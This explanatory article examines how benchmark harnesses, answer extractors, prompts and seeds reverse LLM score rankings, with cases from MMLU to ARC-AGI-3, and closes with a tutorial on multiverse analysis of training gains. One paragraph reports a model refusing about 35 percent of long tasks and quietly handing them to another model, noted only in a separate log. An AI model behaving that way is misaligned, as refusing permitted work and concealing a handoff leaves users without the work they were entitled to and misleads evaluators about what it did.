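On MMLU, LLaMA 65B scores 7.8 points higher than Falcon 40B with the original code but 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's. The benchmark has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error cannot explain the reversal. Switching from the original code to EleutherAI's lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 14.8 points and Falcon 40B's by 3.1, while GPT-NeoX, which had scored close to chance, gained 7.1.

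The prompts differed slightly too. EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring method is the more likely cause, because HELM's prompt also differs from the original, yet its scores are within 2.4 points of the original's for all eight models.

Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's code to match the original, but evaluators did not settle on one method. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described published scores as hard to compare, and introduced a leaderboard with standardised prompts. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, evaluators now usually give the model no worked examples and have it write the letter of its answer at temperature zero.

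### A full stop in the wrong place

Later in 2023 Hugging Face added DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the company removed it about three weeks later because most models were scoring below 10 out of 100 and some of the better models scored lower than weaker ones.

The harness stopped each response at the first full stop. A model that began to write 12.25 got no further than 12, and no model correctly answered any question with a decimal answer. Another problem was that stronger models copied the pattern of the worked examples, so after answering they kept writing the next passage until they reached a full stop. A user commenting on Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) found Mistral 7B doing this after a correct answer.

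DROP's main score, F1, measures how far the words in a response overlap with those in the key. In one example the key was 10, and the response was 10 followed by a line break and part of a sentence about a census. The scoring program also failed to recognise a number directly before a line break, so this response got zero. Without that second fault, one of its seven distinct words would have matched:

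*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1/7) × 1 / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25*

A correct answer would still have lost three quarters of its marks because of the text after it.

Hugging Face tried cutting the stored responses at the first line break instead. DROP scores then correlated well with the models' results on other tests, which they had not done before. The fault had therefore distorted the order of the models as well as their scores. A full correction required new responses to more than half of the questions, and the leaderboard's last update had already taken eight years of GPU time.

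The fault was in the benchmark's official code, which EleutherAI had followed closely. Using a benchmark's own implementation makes scores comparable with earlier ones, but it also preserves any mistakes. Scores also varied for reasons other than the settings. A user on Hugging Face's forum reported that one model's DROP score fell from 20.6 to 14.6 when the harness processed eight prompts at a time instead of two.

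### Re-scoring 3,751 models

The leaderboard's mathematics test had 1,324 difficult competition problems. To get credit, a model had to give its answer in a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct". In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the scoring program with Math-Verify, which accepts answers in many forms. The company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results for every model submitted.

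The old program often found no answer in a response that ended with a box or an ordinary sentence. When it did find one, it could fail to match 0.333333 to 1/3, or "k = 1" to 1.

The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, mainly because those models put their answers in boxes. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models now lead it. On the overall leaderboard, which averages several tests, some models rose by 200 places or more, but the top four stayed the same.

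The old program penalised boxed answers, while the box-only extractors in Lyu's study rewarded them. A developer who trained a model to box its answers could have seen a false gain with those extractors and a false loss with the old program.

### Impossible puzzles and faulty tests

Test items that no model could pass can also make a score misleading. This was part of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

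Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the model Claude Opus. One objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for *n* disks has

*2^n − 1 moves*

At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and listing them for 13 takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models could generate. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain rules, have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat for three, yet the Apple study counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Models that could not list the moves for 15 disks could write a short program that generates them.

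The River Crossing objection is correct. The objection about output length explains less, because the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, and eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,600 tokens. Writing a program is also a different task, and solutions to this puzzle are common in programming textbooks. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

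In new tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. This removed the pressure on output length, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The apparent collapse on River Crossing was therefore due to the use of unsolvable puzzles, while the Tower of Hanoi failure was at least partly real. The dispute was about how high the models scored rather than how they ranked, and all of them are now well out of date.

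Faulty tests were harder to spot in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a change to a program's code, and automated tests check whether it works. In an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that were not in the description.

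Those 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model could lose up to about 16 points for solutions that match the description. But a model that has memorized the original fix may use the expected function name and pass. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data, so a rise in the score could come from memorizing more of the published fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of re-scoring models with corrected tests, so the effect of corrected tests on the models' ranking is unknown.

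### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most prominent current case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, and 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

The original harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages.

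A more elaborate scaffold raised the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. It scored 95.4 percent on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because they used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result.

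OpenAI's 38.3 percent is higher than the 30.2 percent in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the best official score at the time, but the two scores come from different sets of games. The Claude model played a semi-private set on the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The Decoder quotes the benchmark's organisers as replying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

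They have since published both kinds of score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features its developer designed for it. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what each can do with its developer's tools. These are different estimands, so averaging the two scores would make little sense.

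The harness also changes the measured benefit of reasoning. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning, 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at all six reasoning settings. Going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points on the standard harness and 1.9 with the adapter.

The results summary in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 percent score. Comparing that with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8 percent suggests an improvement of 92.1 points, a mistake that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects. With both models on the standard harness, the improvement is 54.9 points, which is still very large.

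GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026 and became the first model to reach 100 percent with an adapter. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on that harness in November and 81.2 percent in the December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Comparing the 100 with the 81.2 can't show which model is better, because Fable had no score with an adapter and might also have reached 100.

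ARC Prize's *Results* appears to supply the missing number, listing 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2. It doesn't name the harness, but the best standard score in December was 81.2 percent, so this must be an adapted run.

| Model | Standard | Adapted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
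| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The top two models swap places on these figures. Fable's 10.9-point lead on the standard harness is substantial, but GPT-6.2's 2.3-point lead with the adapter is smaller than the spread between GPT-6 Astra's own adapted runs. It is safer to conclude that Fable's lead disappears than that GPT-6.2 is better. The adapted scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. GPT-6.2 improves on GPT-6 by 7.6 points on the standard harness and by 0.1 with the adapter.

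A published score sometimes reflects the work of more than one model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response. The evaluators therefore compared Fable with other models both on the tasks it had completed alone and on those where Opus had helped.

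### How such cases come to light

These cases show that reversals happen, but not how often, because people are more likely to investigate and publish striking reversals than cases where a new answer extractor changed nothing. Controlled tests tend to find smaller effects. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, for instance, changing the extractor made little difference to most models.

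Math-Verify comes closest to a count of reversals, since Hugging Face re-scored every model on the leaderboard. But the company had looked into that test because users were complaining about it, and the average change of 4.66 points reflects replacing a scoring program already known to be faulty.

The cases are also biased towards scores that were too low. The MMLU, DROP, Math-Verify and ARC-AGI-3 investigations all began when a good model did worse than expected. The SWE-bench audit looked only at problems that a model had trouble solving, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept wrong code. Faults that inflate a score, or that understate the base model and so inflate a training gain, are probably more common than these cases suggest.

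## How to run a multiverse analysis of a training gain

Developers can look for faults like these before they publish a gain. The method is the same as in psychology and economics, except that each specification produces a difference between two models' scores.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to machine learning with a comparison of this kind. Researchers disagreed about whether Adam, a popular training algorithm, produces better image classifiers than a simpler algorithm. Bell and colleagues varied two training settings and calculated the difference in accuracy for each combination. The simpler algorithm did better over a wide middle range of learning rates (the size of each training update), and Adam tended to do better outside it. The learning rate explained about 99 percent of the variation in the difference, so a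 researcher who tested only one rate could have reached either conclusion, depending on the rate.

For a training gain, the settings to vary are those of the evaluation. The steps are:

1. State the claim. Name the two models, the behaviour that improved and the conditions in which it should hold. "Training made the model safer" is too vague. "After training, the model gives real help with fewer dangerous requests" tells the evaluator what the scoring rule has to detect.
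2. List every setting between the test items and the score, with the alternatives that other evaluators use. Include defaults that nobody chose, such as a built-in system prompt.
3. Drop the indefensible options, such as an extractor that misses plainly stated answers. Separate the options that change the question.
4. Fix the list before seeing any scores, along with the summary statistic and the result that would count against the claim. Use items from outside the test to try out the settings.
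5. Run both models on the same items under every specification.
6. Report truncation and extraction rates for each model next to its scores.
7. Plot the gains in order of size, with the choices behind each one below.

### Drawing up the list

Some choices are easy to miss. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, ran a multiverse analysis of fairness in models that predict who has public health insurance in the United States. They looked for decisions that people make out of habit, such as how to group ages, and decisions that people may not recognise as decisions, such as a cut-off that depends on the budget.

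Simson and colleagues then evaluated each model in 28 ways. Their fairness measure runs from 0 to 1, and for 94.5 percent of the models, the best and worst results were at least 0.9 apart. But some of the 28 evaluations left small racial groups out of the test, a practice the researchers strongly discourage. The range therefore shows how far a dishonest developer could move the result, and it is wider than the uncertainty an honest developer faces.

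Evaluators also have to decide which choices to average over. Del Giudice and Gangestad's types of decision help with this, and *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) offers a simpler rule based on how people report results. If people name the setting when they report a result, as in "accuracy with two worked examples", the evaluator analyzes each option separately. If they don't name it and the options are interchangeable, as with the exact wording of the instructions, the evaluator averages over them. When in doubt, the evaluator keeps the options separate.

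Li and Ni tested the rule on 15 small open models. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without worked examples but lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Across four benchmarks, they found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

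Each separate analysis uses less data, which makes it more likely to miss a real difference between models. In Li and Ni's simulations with stable rankings, separate analyses identified the better model in 89.5 percent of pairs, compared with almost 100 percent for the average.

A reversal can also reveal an unsuitable option. Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, which did badly when the worked examples were in the same message as the question. When Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, its accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 67 to 89 percent. An evaluator who finds this in a trial run has a good reason to drop the single-message layout. Dropping it after seeing that it spoils a gain is much harder to defend, so the report should give the date and effect of any later change to the list of options.

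Readers also need the list itself, which Gringras did not include in the paper for the exploratory curve of 384 specifications.

### Stored responses and new ones

The number of specifications is a poor guide to the cost of an analysis, because many of them can share the same responses.

| Choice | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| Answer extractor, keyword list | Re-score stored responses |
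| Cut-off on a judge's scale, treatment of missing answers | Recalculate from stored marks |
| Judge model, rubric, wording of the judge's instructions | Send stored responses to the judge again |
| Lower token limit | Cut stored responses at the new limit, then re-score |
| Higher token limit | Generate again, at least for truncated responses |
| Letter probabilities instead of written answers | Run the model again, unless the harness saved the probabilities |
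| Prompt template, system prompt, worked examples | Generate again |
| Temperature, reasoning mode, inference engine, scaffold | Generate again |

Evaluators should generate responses at the highest token limit on the list and save them in full, with the exact prompt and the reason each response stopped. They can then cut the saved responses to get results for the lower limits. This removes a source of noise, since two separate runs at different limits might differ by chance. Cutting doesn't work if the harness tells the model its limit, or if a company hides part of the model's reasoning.

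Lyu recommends naming the extractor behind every number, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and re-scoring the same responses with an extractor that reads both models' answers. These practices need no new training, and Lyu did all the re-scoring on a laptop. The first practice is not yet universal. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Thirteen were scored from answers extracted from text, one was scored from probabilities, and three had no explanation of the scoring.

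Extraction rates can rule out a comparison. Lyu could not use two pairs of models because almost every response from their shared base model ran to the token limit. Lyu allows the two models' extraction rates to differ by up to 20 points, which is generous, because a difference that large would create a false gain of 12 points if 60 percent of the answers that were not extracted were correct. The rates in the main result were 87 percent for the base models and 88 percent for the trained ones, which is much more reassuring than the rule.

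### Twelve gains from one training step

Suppose a developer claims that safety training made a model less likely to help with dangerous requests. The evaluator chooses three prompt templates, two token limits and two scorers. One scorer is a keyword check for refusal phrases, and the other is a judge that uses a rubric to assess whether the response gives real help. The table shows an invented gain, in percentage points, for each of the 12 specifications.

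| Scorer | Token limit | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Short | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Keyword | Long | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Rubric judge | Short | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Rubric judge | Long | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With 500 requests, the evaluator needs only 3,000 new responses, because the short-limit versions can be made by truncating the long ones. Adding a third scorer would require no new responses, while adding a fourth template would require 1,000.

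The gains, in order of size, are −1, 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The median is 6, but no specification gives a gain between 4 and 8. On a specification curve, the six lowest gains would all have a dot for the judge and the six highest a dot for the keyword check. The average gain is 9.8 points with the keyword check and 1.8 with the judge.

Variance shares measure how much each choice contributes to the spread. In a grid where every option appears equally often with every other, the share for a choice is

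*share = sum over specifications of (average gain for its option − overall average)² / sum over specifications of (its gain − overall average)²*

The overall average is 5.83. The two scorers' averages are each 4 points from it, so the numerator for the scorer is 12 × 4² = 192. The denominator is 221.7.

| Choice | Average gains | Numerator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 9.8, 1.8 | 192.0 | 87% |
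| Template | 7.3, 6.3, 4.0 | 22.2 | 10% |
| Token limit | 6.3, 5.3 | 3.0 | 1% |
| Everything else | | 4.5 | 2% |

The last row covers chance and combinations of choices whose effects don't simply add together. Because each figure in the grid is a difference between two models, the 87 percent describes an interaction between the scorer and the training.

The overall average of 5.8 points and the median of 6 describe neither scorer's result, so the evaluator has to decide which scorer measures the claim. Here the claim is about real help, which only the rubric measures. The result is therefore a gain of about 1.8 points, with a range from −1 to 4. The keyword result is still worth reporting as evidence that the model learned to use refusal phrases. If the developer had claimed only that the model now declines in a recognisable way, the relevant figure would have been 9.8 points.

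After this decision, the evaluator should recalculate the shares for the judge alone. The template accounts for 92 percent of the remaining variance, up from 10 percent of the variance across the whole grid. Templates 1 and 2 give gains of 2 to 4 points, and template 3 gives −1 and 0. The evaluator should then read both models' responses to template 3, in case the template confuses one of the models.

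Variance shares depend on the options in the grid. If the evaluator added a badly worded template, the template's share would rise and the scorer's would fall, even though neither model had changed. A large share shows which choice to examine, but it is not a fixed property of the model or the benchmark.

Crainic, Yee and Koh calculate similar shares in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, using Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, a 2026 method for studies that use language models as simulated survey respondents. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of worked examples, which gave 2,592 combinations, and used 600 specifications on three questions from an American election survey. The gap between the simulated political parties went in the same direction in 95, 95 and 83 percent of specifications. For the gun control question, framing explained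 16 percent of the variance and the choice of model 6.5 percent, while for the other two questions the choice of model explained the most.

An effect can keep the same direction under nearly every prompt and still be much too large. In their results, the simulated gap between the parties on the well-posed questions was about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real respondents.

### Swapping the labels

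The null test for specification curves, which shuffles the variable of interest, needs only a small change for a training gain. If training made no difference, it is arbitrary which of the two responses to an item carries the label "before" and which carries "after". The evaluator can therefore swap them at random:

1. Toss a coin for each item. If it lands heads, swap the two models' marks on that item in all 12 specifications.
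2. Recalculate the 12 gains and a summary, such as the average gain with the judge.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the summary is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

Let *d(i, s)* be the trained model's mark on item *i* under specification *s* minus the base model's mark. A swap reverses its sign, so each repetition gives

*shuffled gain under s = 100 × average over items of e(i) × d(i, s)*

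where *e(i)* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It depends on the item but not on the specification, because the 12 results come from the same items and often from the same responses. An item that happens to favour the trained model under one template will probably favour it under the others too. With a separate coin toss for each specification, these accidents would average out in the shuffled data, though they don't in the real data. In the extreme case of 12 identical specifications, the shuffled averages would vary √12, or about 3.5, times too little, and chance results would look highly significant.

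If the summary is an average, the evaluator can save work by averaging each item's differences over the specifications and running an ordinary paired test on the results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that runs this test and reads the output of two common evaluation harnesses. Related items, such as several questions about one passage, should share a coin toss.

Li and Ni checked their procedure by shuffling model labels within items. The procedure falsely detected a difference between at least one pair of models in 5.0 to 7.0 percent of the shuffled benchmarks, close to the intended 5 percent.

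A significant result over all 12 specifications would mean little in the example, because the keyword gains alone could produce it. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, point out that the original specification curve test can show only that at least one specification has an effect. Their method also gives a minimum number of specifications with an effect and identifies particular ones, even if the researcher chooses a specification after seeing the results. It is designed for regressions, so an evaluator would have to express the comparison as a regression, with each item's marks forming a cluster.

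A simpler way to identify particular specifications is to divide each gain by its standard error and record the largest absolute value in every shuffle. A specification passes if its real value exceeds 95 percent of those maxima. This threshold is stricter than the usual 1.96 standard errors. Li and Ni use a similar one, which reached 3.5 standard errors for their 210 comparisons on ARC-Easy.

In the example, the evaluator should test the judge's six specifications as a separate group. If the two models' marks differ on a quarter of 500 items, the standard error of a single gain is about 2.2 points, and averaging six closely related specifications reduces it only a little. A gain of 1.8 points would not be significant. The evaluator would need roughly 2,900 items for the confidence interval around a gain of that size to exclude zero in a typical sample.

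### Repeating the training

The label-swap test checks whether two particular models differ. The claim that a training method works is broader, because the same method would have produced a somewhat different model with another random seed, which sets the order of the training data and other chance elements. Swapping labels or adding more items, templates and judges can't measure this variation, since the trained model stays the same.

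Variation between runs of the same recipe can be larger than the gains that developers report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe. Two runs scored about 76 percent and the other scored 68.7, a spread larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study.

 

The runs also differed in how often responses left out the requested answer line, from 3 to 41 percent, so a strict extractor could make one run look far worse than another. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

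Other studies find smaller but still important differences. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, with three training seeds for each agent. Most standard deviations between seeds were 1 to 3 points, but one agent's coding scores had a standard deviation of 6.9. That agent's average result was 1.2 points below the starting model, so a single lucky run could easily have shown a gain.

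*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, turns such figures into a threshold. If scores from one recipe have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Two recipes with one run each must therefore differ by more than

*1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ*

before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. With σ = 2 points, that is 5.5 points. A training gain has a lower threshold, because the base model is fixed and only the trained model varies. One run would need a gain of more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points, and averaging five runs would reduce the standard error from 2 points to 0.9.

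Ideally, the evaluator repeats the whole multiverse for each seed, as Simson and colleagues did with five seeds in their fairness study. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can reasonably run the other seeds on only a few specifications that gave very different gains for the first seed. A developer who has only one training run can still publish a gain, but should claim it only for that model, not for the method.

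### Covering a large grid cheaply

A full grid grows quickly. Ten templates, four system prompts, three temperatures and two reasoning modes require 240 sets of responses per model, before counting the choice of scorer.

Random sampling works well for finding the most important choices. Simson and colleagues compared the variance shares from a full grid of 61,440 combinations of model design choices with those from random samples of the grid. With samples of 1 percent, the correlation between the two sets of shares averaged 0.996. The rank correlation was only 0.53, so the samples identified the few choices that mattered but did not rank the minor ones reliably. One percent of that grid is about 614 combinations, and the same fraction of a small grid would be too few to be useful.

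For settings on a continuous scale, such as temperature, Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next settings to test, choosing those that would reduce the uncertainty most. Their comparison of training algorithms took only 96 trials.

Evaluators can also skip items. Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which gives a model only some of the items under each template and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes

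*probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(template effect − item difficulty)))*

The method spreads the available runs evenly over templates and items, estimates one number for each template and one for each item, and uses them to predict the missing results. On MMLU, it estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates from about as many responses as two ordinary evaluations need. With 1,000 items and two models, it would need about 4,000 responses instead of 200,000.

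PromptEval estimates typical scores more accurately than extreme ones, which is a drawback when a safety claim depends on the worst template. Its simple formula also assumes that a better template helps equally with every item, on the formula's scale. For a training gain, the evaluator should fit the formula separately to the models before and after training, because a shared template effect would rule out the interaction between template and training that the analysis is meant to detect.

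The same approach works for a judge's prompt. Polo and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the AlpacaEval judge's prompt and estimated the results for four models from about 2 percent of the possible judgements. The models' ranking changed in 36 percent of the versions, although the four had similar abilities.

### Shared prompts and separately tuned prompts

So far, both models have received the same templates. A developer might object that this is unfair to one of them, and some evidence supports the objection. Polo and colleagues found no templates that worked consistently best across models, and the base model in *Spurious Rewards* scored from 49.4 to 68.8 percent on MATH-500, depending on the prompt.

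The alternative is to give each model the prompt that suits it best. Suppose there are two templates.

| | Template A | Template B | Each model's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Trained model | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Gain | 20 | 6 | 10 |

Testing both models with a shared prompt measures what training changes for someone who keeps using the same prompt. Testing them with separate prompts measures how much training adds for someone willing to find a good prompt for each model. These are different questions, so by Li and Ni's rule they need separate analyses. If each model gets its best prompt from the same set of templates, the gain with separate prompts always lies between the smallest and largest gains with a shared prompt.

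Comparing models on different prompts introduces an error that using the same prompts avoids. Li and Ni compared models with themselves, giving the two copies different halves of the same set of prompts, so any winner was false. The method that averages over settings produced a false winner in 18.7 percent of comparisons. Their stricter method, which requires the same winner with and without worked examples, did so in 3.6 percent.

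Picking the best prompt also creates selection bias. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60 percent with each of 20 prompt templates, and each template is scored on the same 500-item test. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 4 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because the shared items make the errors correlated. But a developer who tunes the prompt only for the trained model, and reports the score from the same items, adds this bias to the gain. Tuning the prompt equally hard for both models removes much of it.

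*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. After an automatic search produces a shortlist of prompts, the method repeatedly splits a fresh set of items in half. One half sets each prompt's weight, the other supplies the scores, and the method averages the weighted scores over ten splits.

They tested it with 11 open models on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. When prompts came from a random search, the best prompt's score averaged 3.1 points above the reference value. That score correctly showed whether the tuned prompts beat the default in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

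The comparison favours SIREN, however, because the reference value uses the same weighting rule, which gives prompts nearly equal weights. Two prompts with accuracies of 30 and 40 percent would get weights of 0.475 and 0.525, for a combined score of about 35. Someone who deploys only the better prompt would get about 40. Part of the 3.1 points is therefore the real advantage of the best prompt over an average one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure mixes this advantage with estimation error.

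For a developer who will deploy one prompt per model, it is simpler to choose the prompts on one set of items and measure the gain on another. Both models should get the same number of candidate prompts and the same tuning items. An evaluator who has already run every template on both models needs no new responses. They can use half of the items to pick each model's best template and the other half to measure both the tuned gain and the gains with shared templates.

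For a safety claim, the evaluator may instead need to test each model under its own worst prompt, because an attacker would use that prompt. The lowest of many measured safety scores is partly bad luck, so the evaluator should again find the worst prompts on one set of requests and measure the gain on another.
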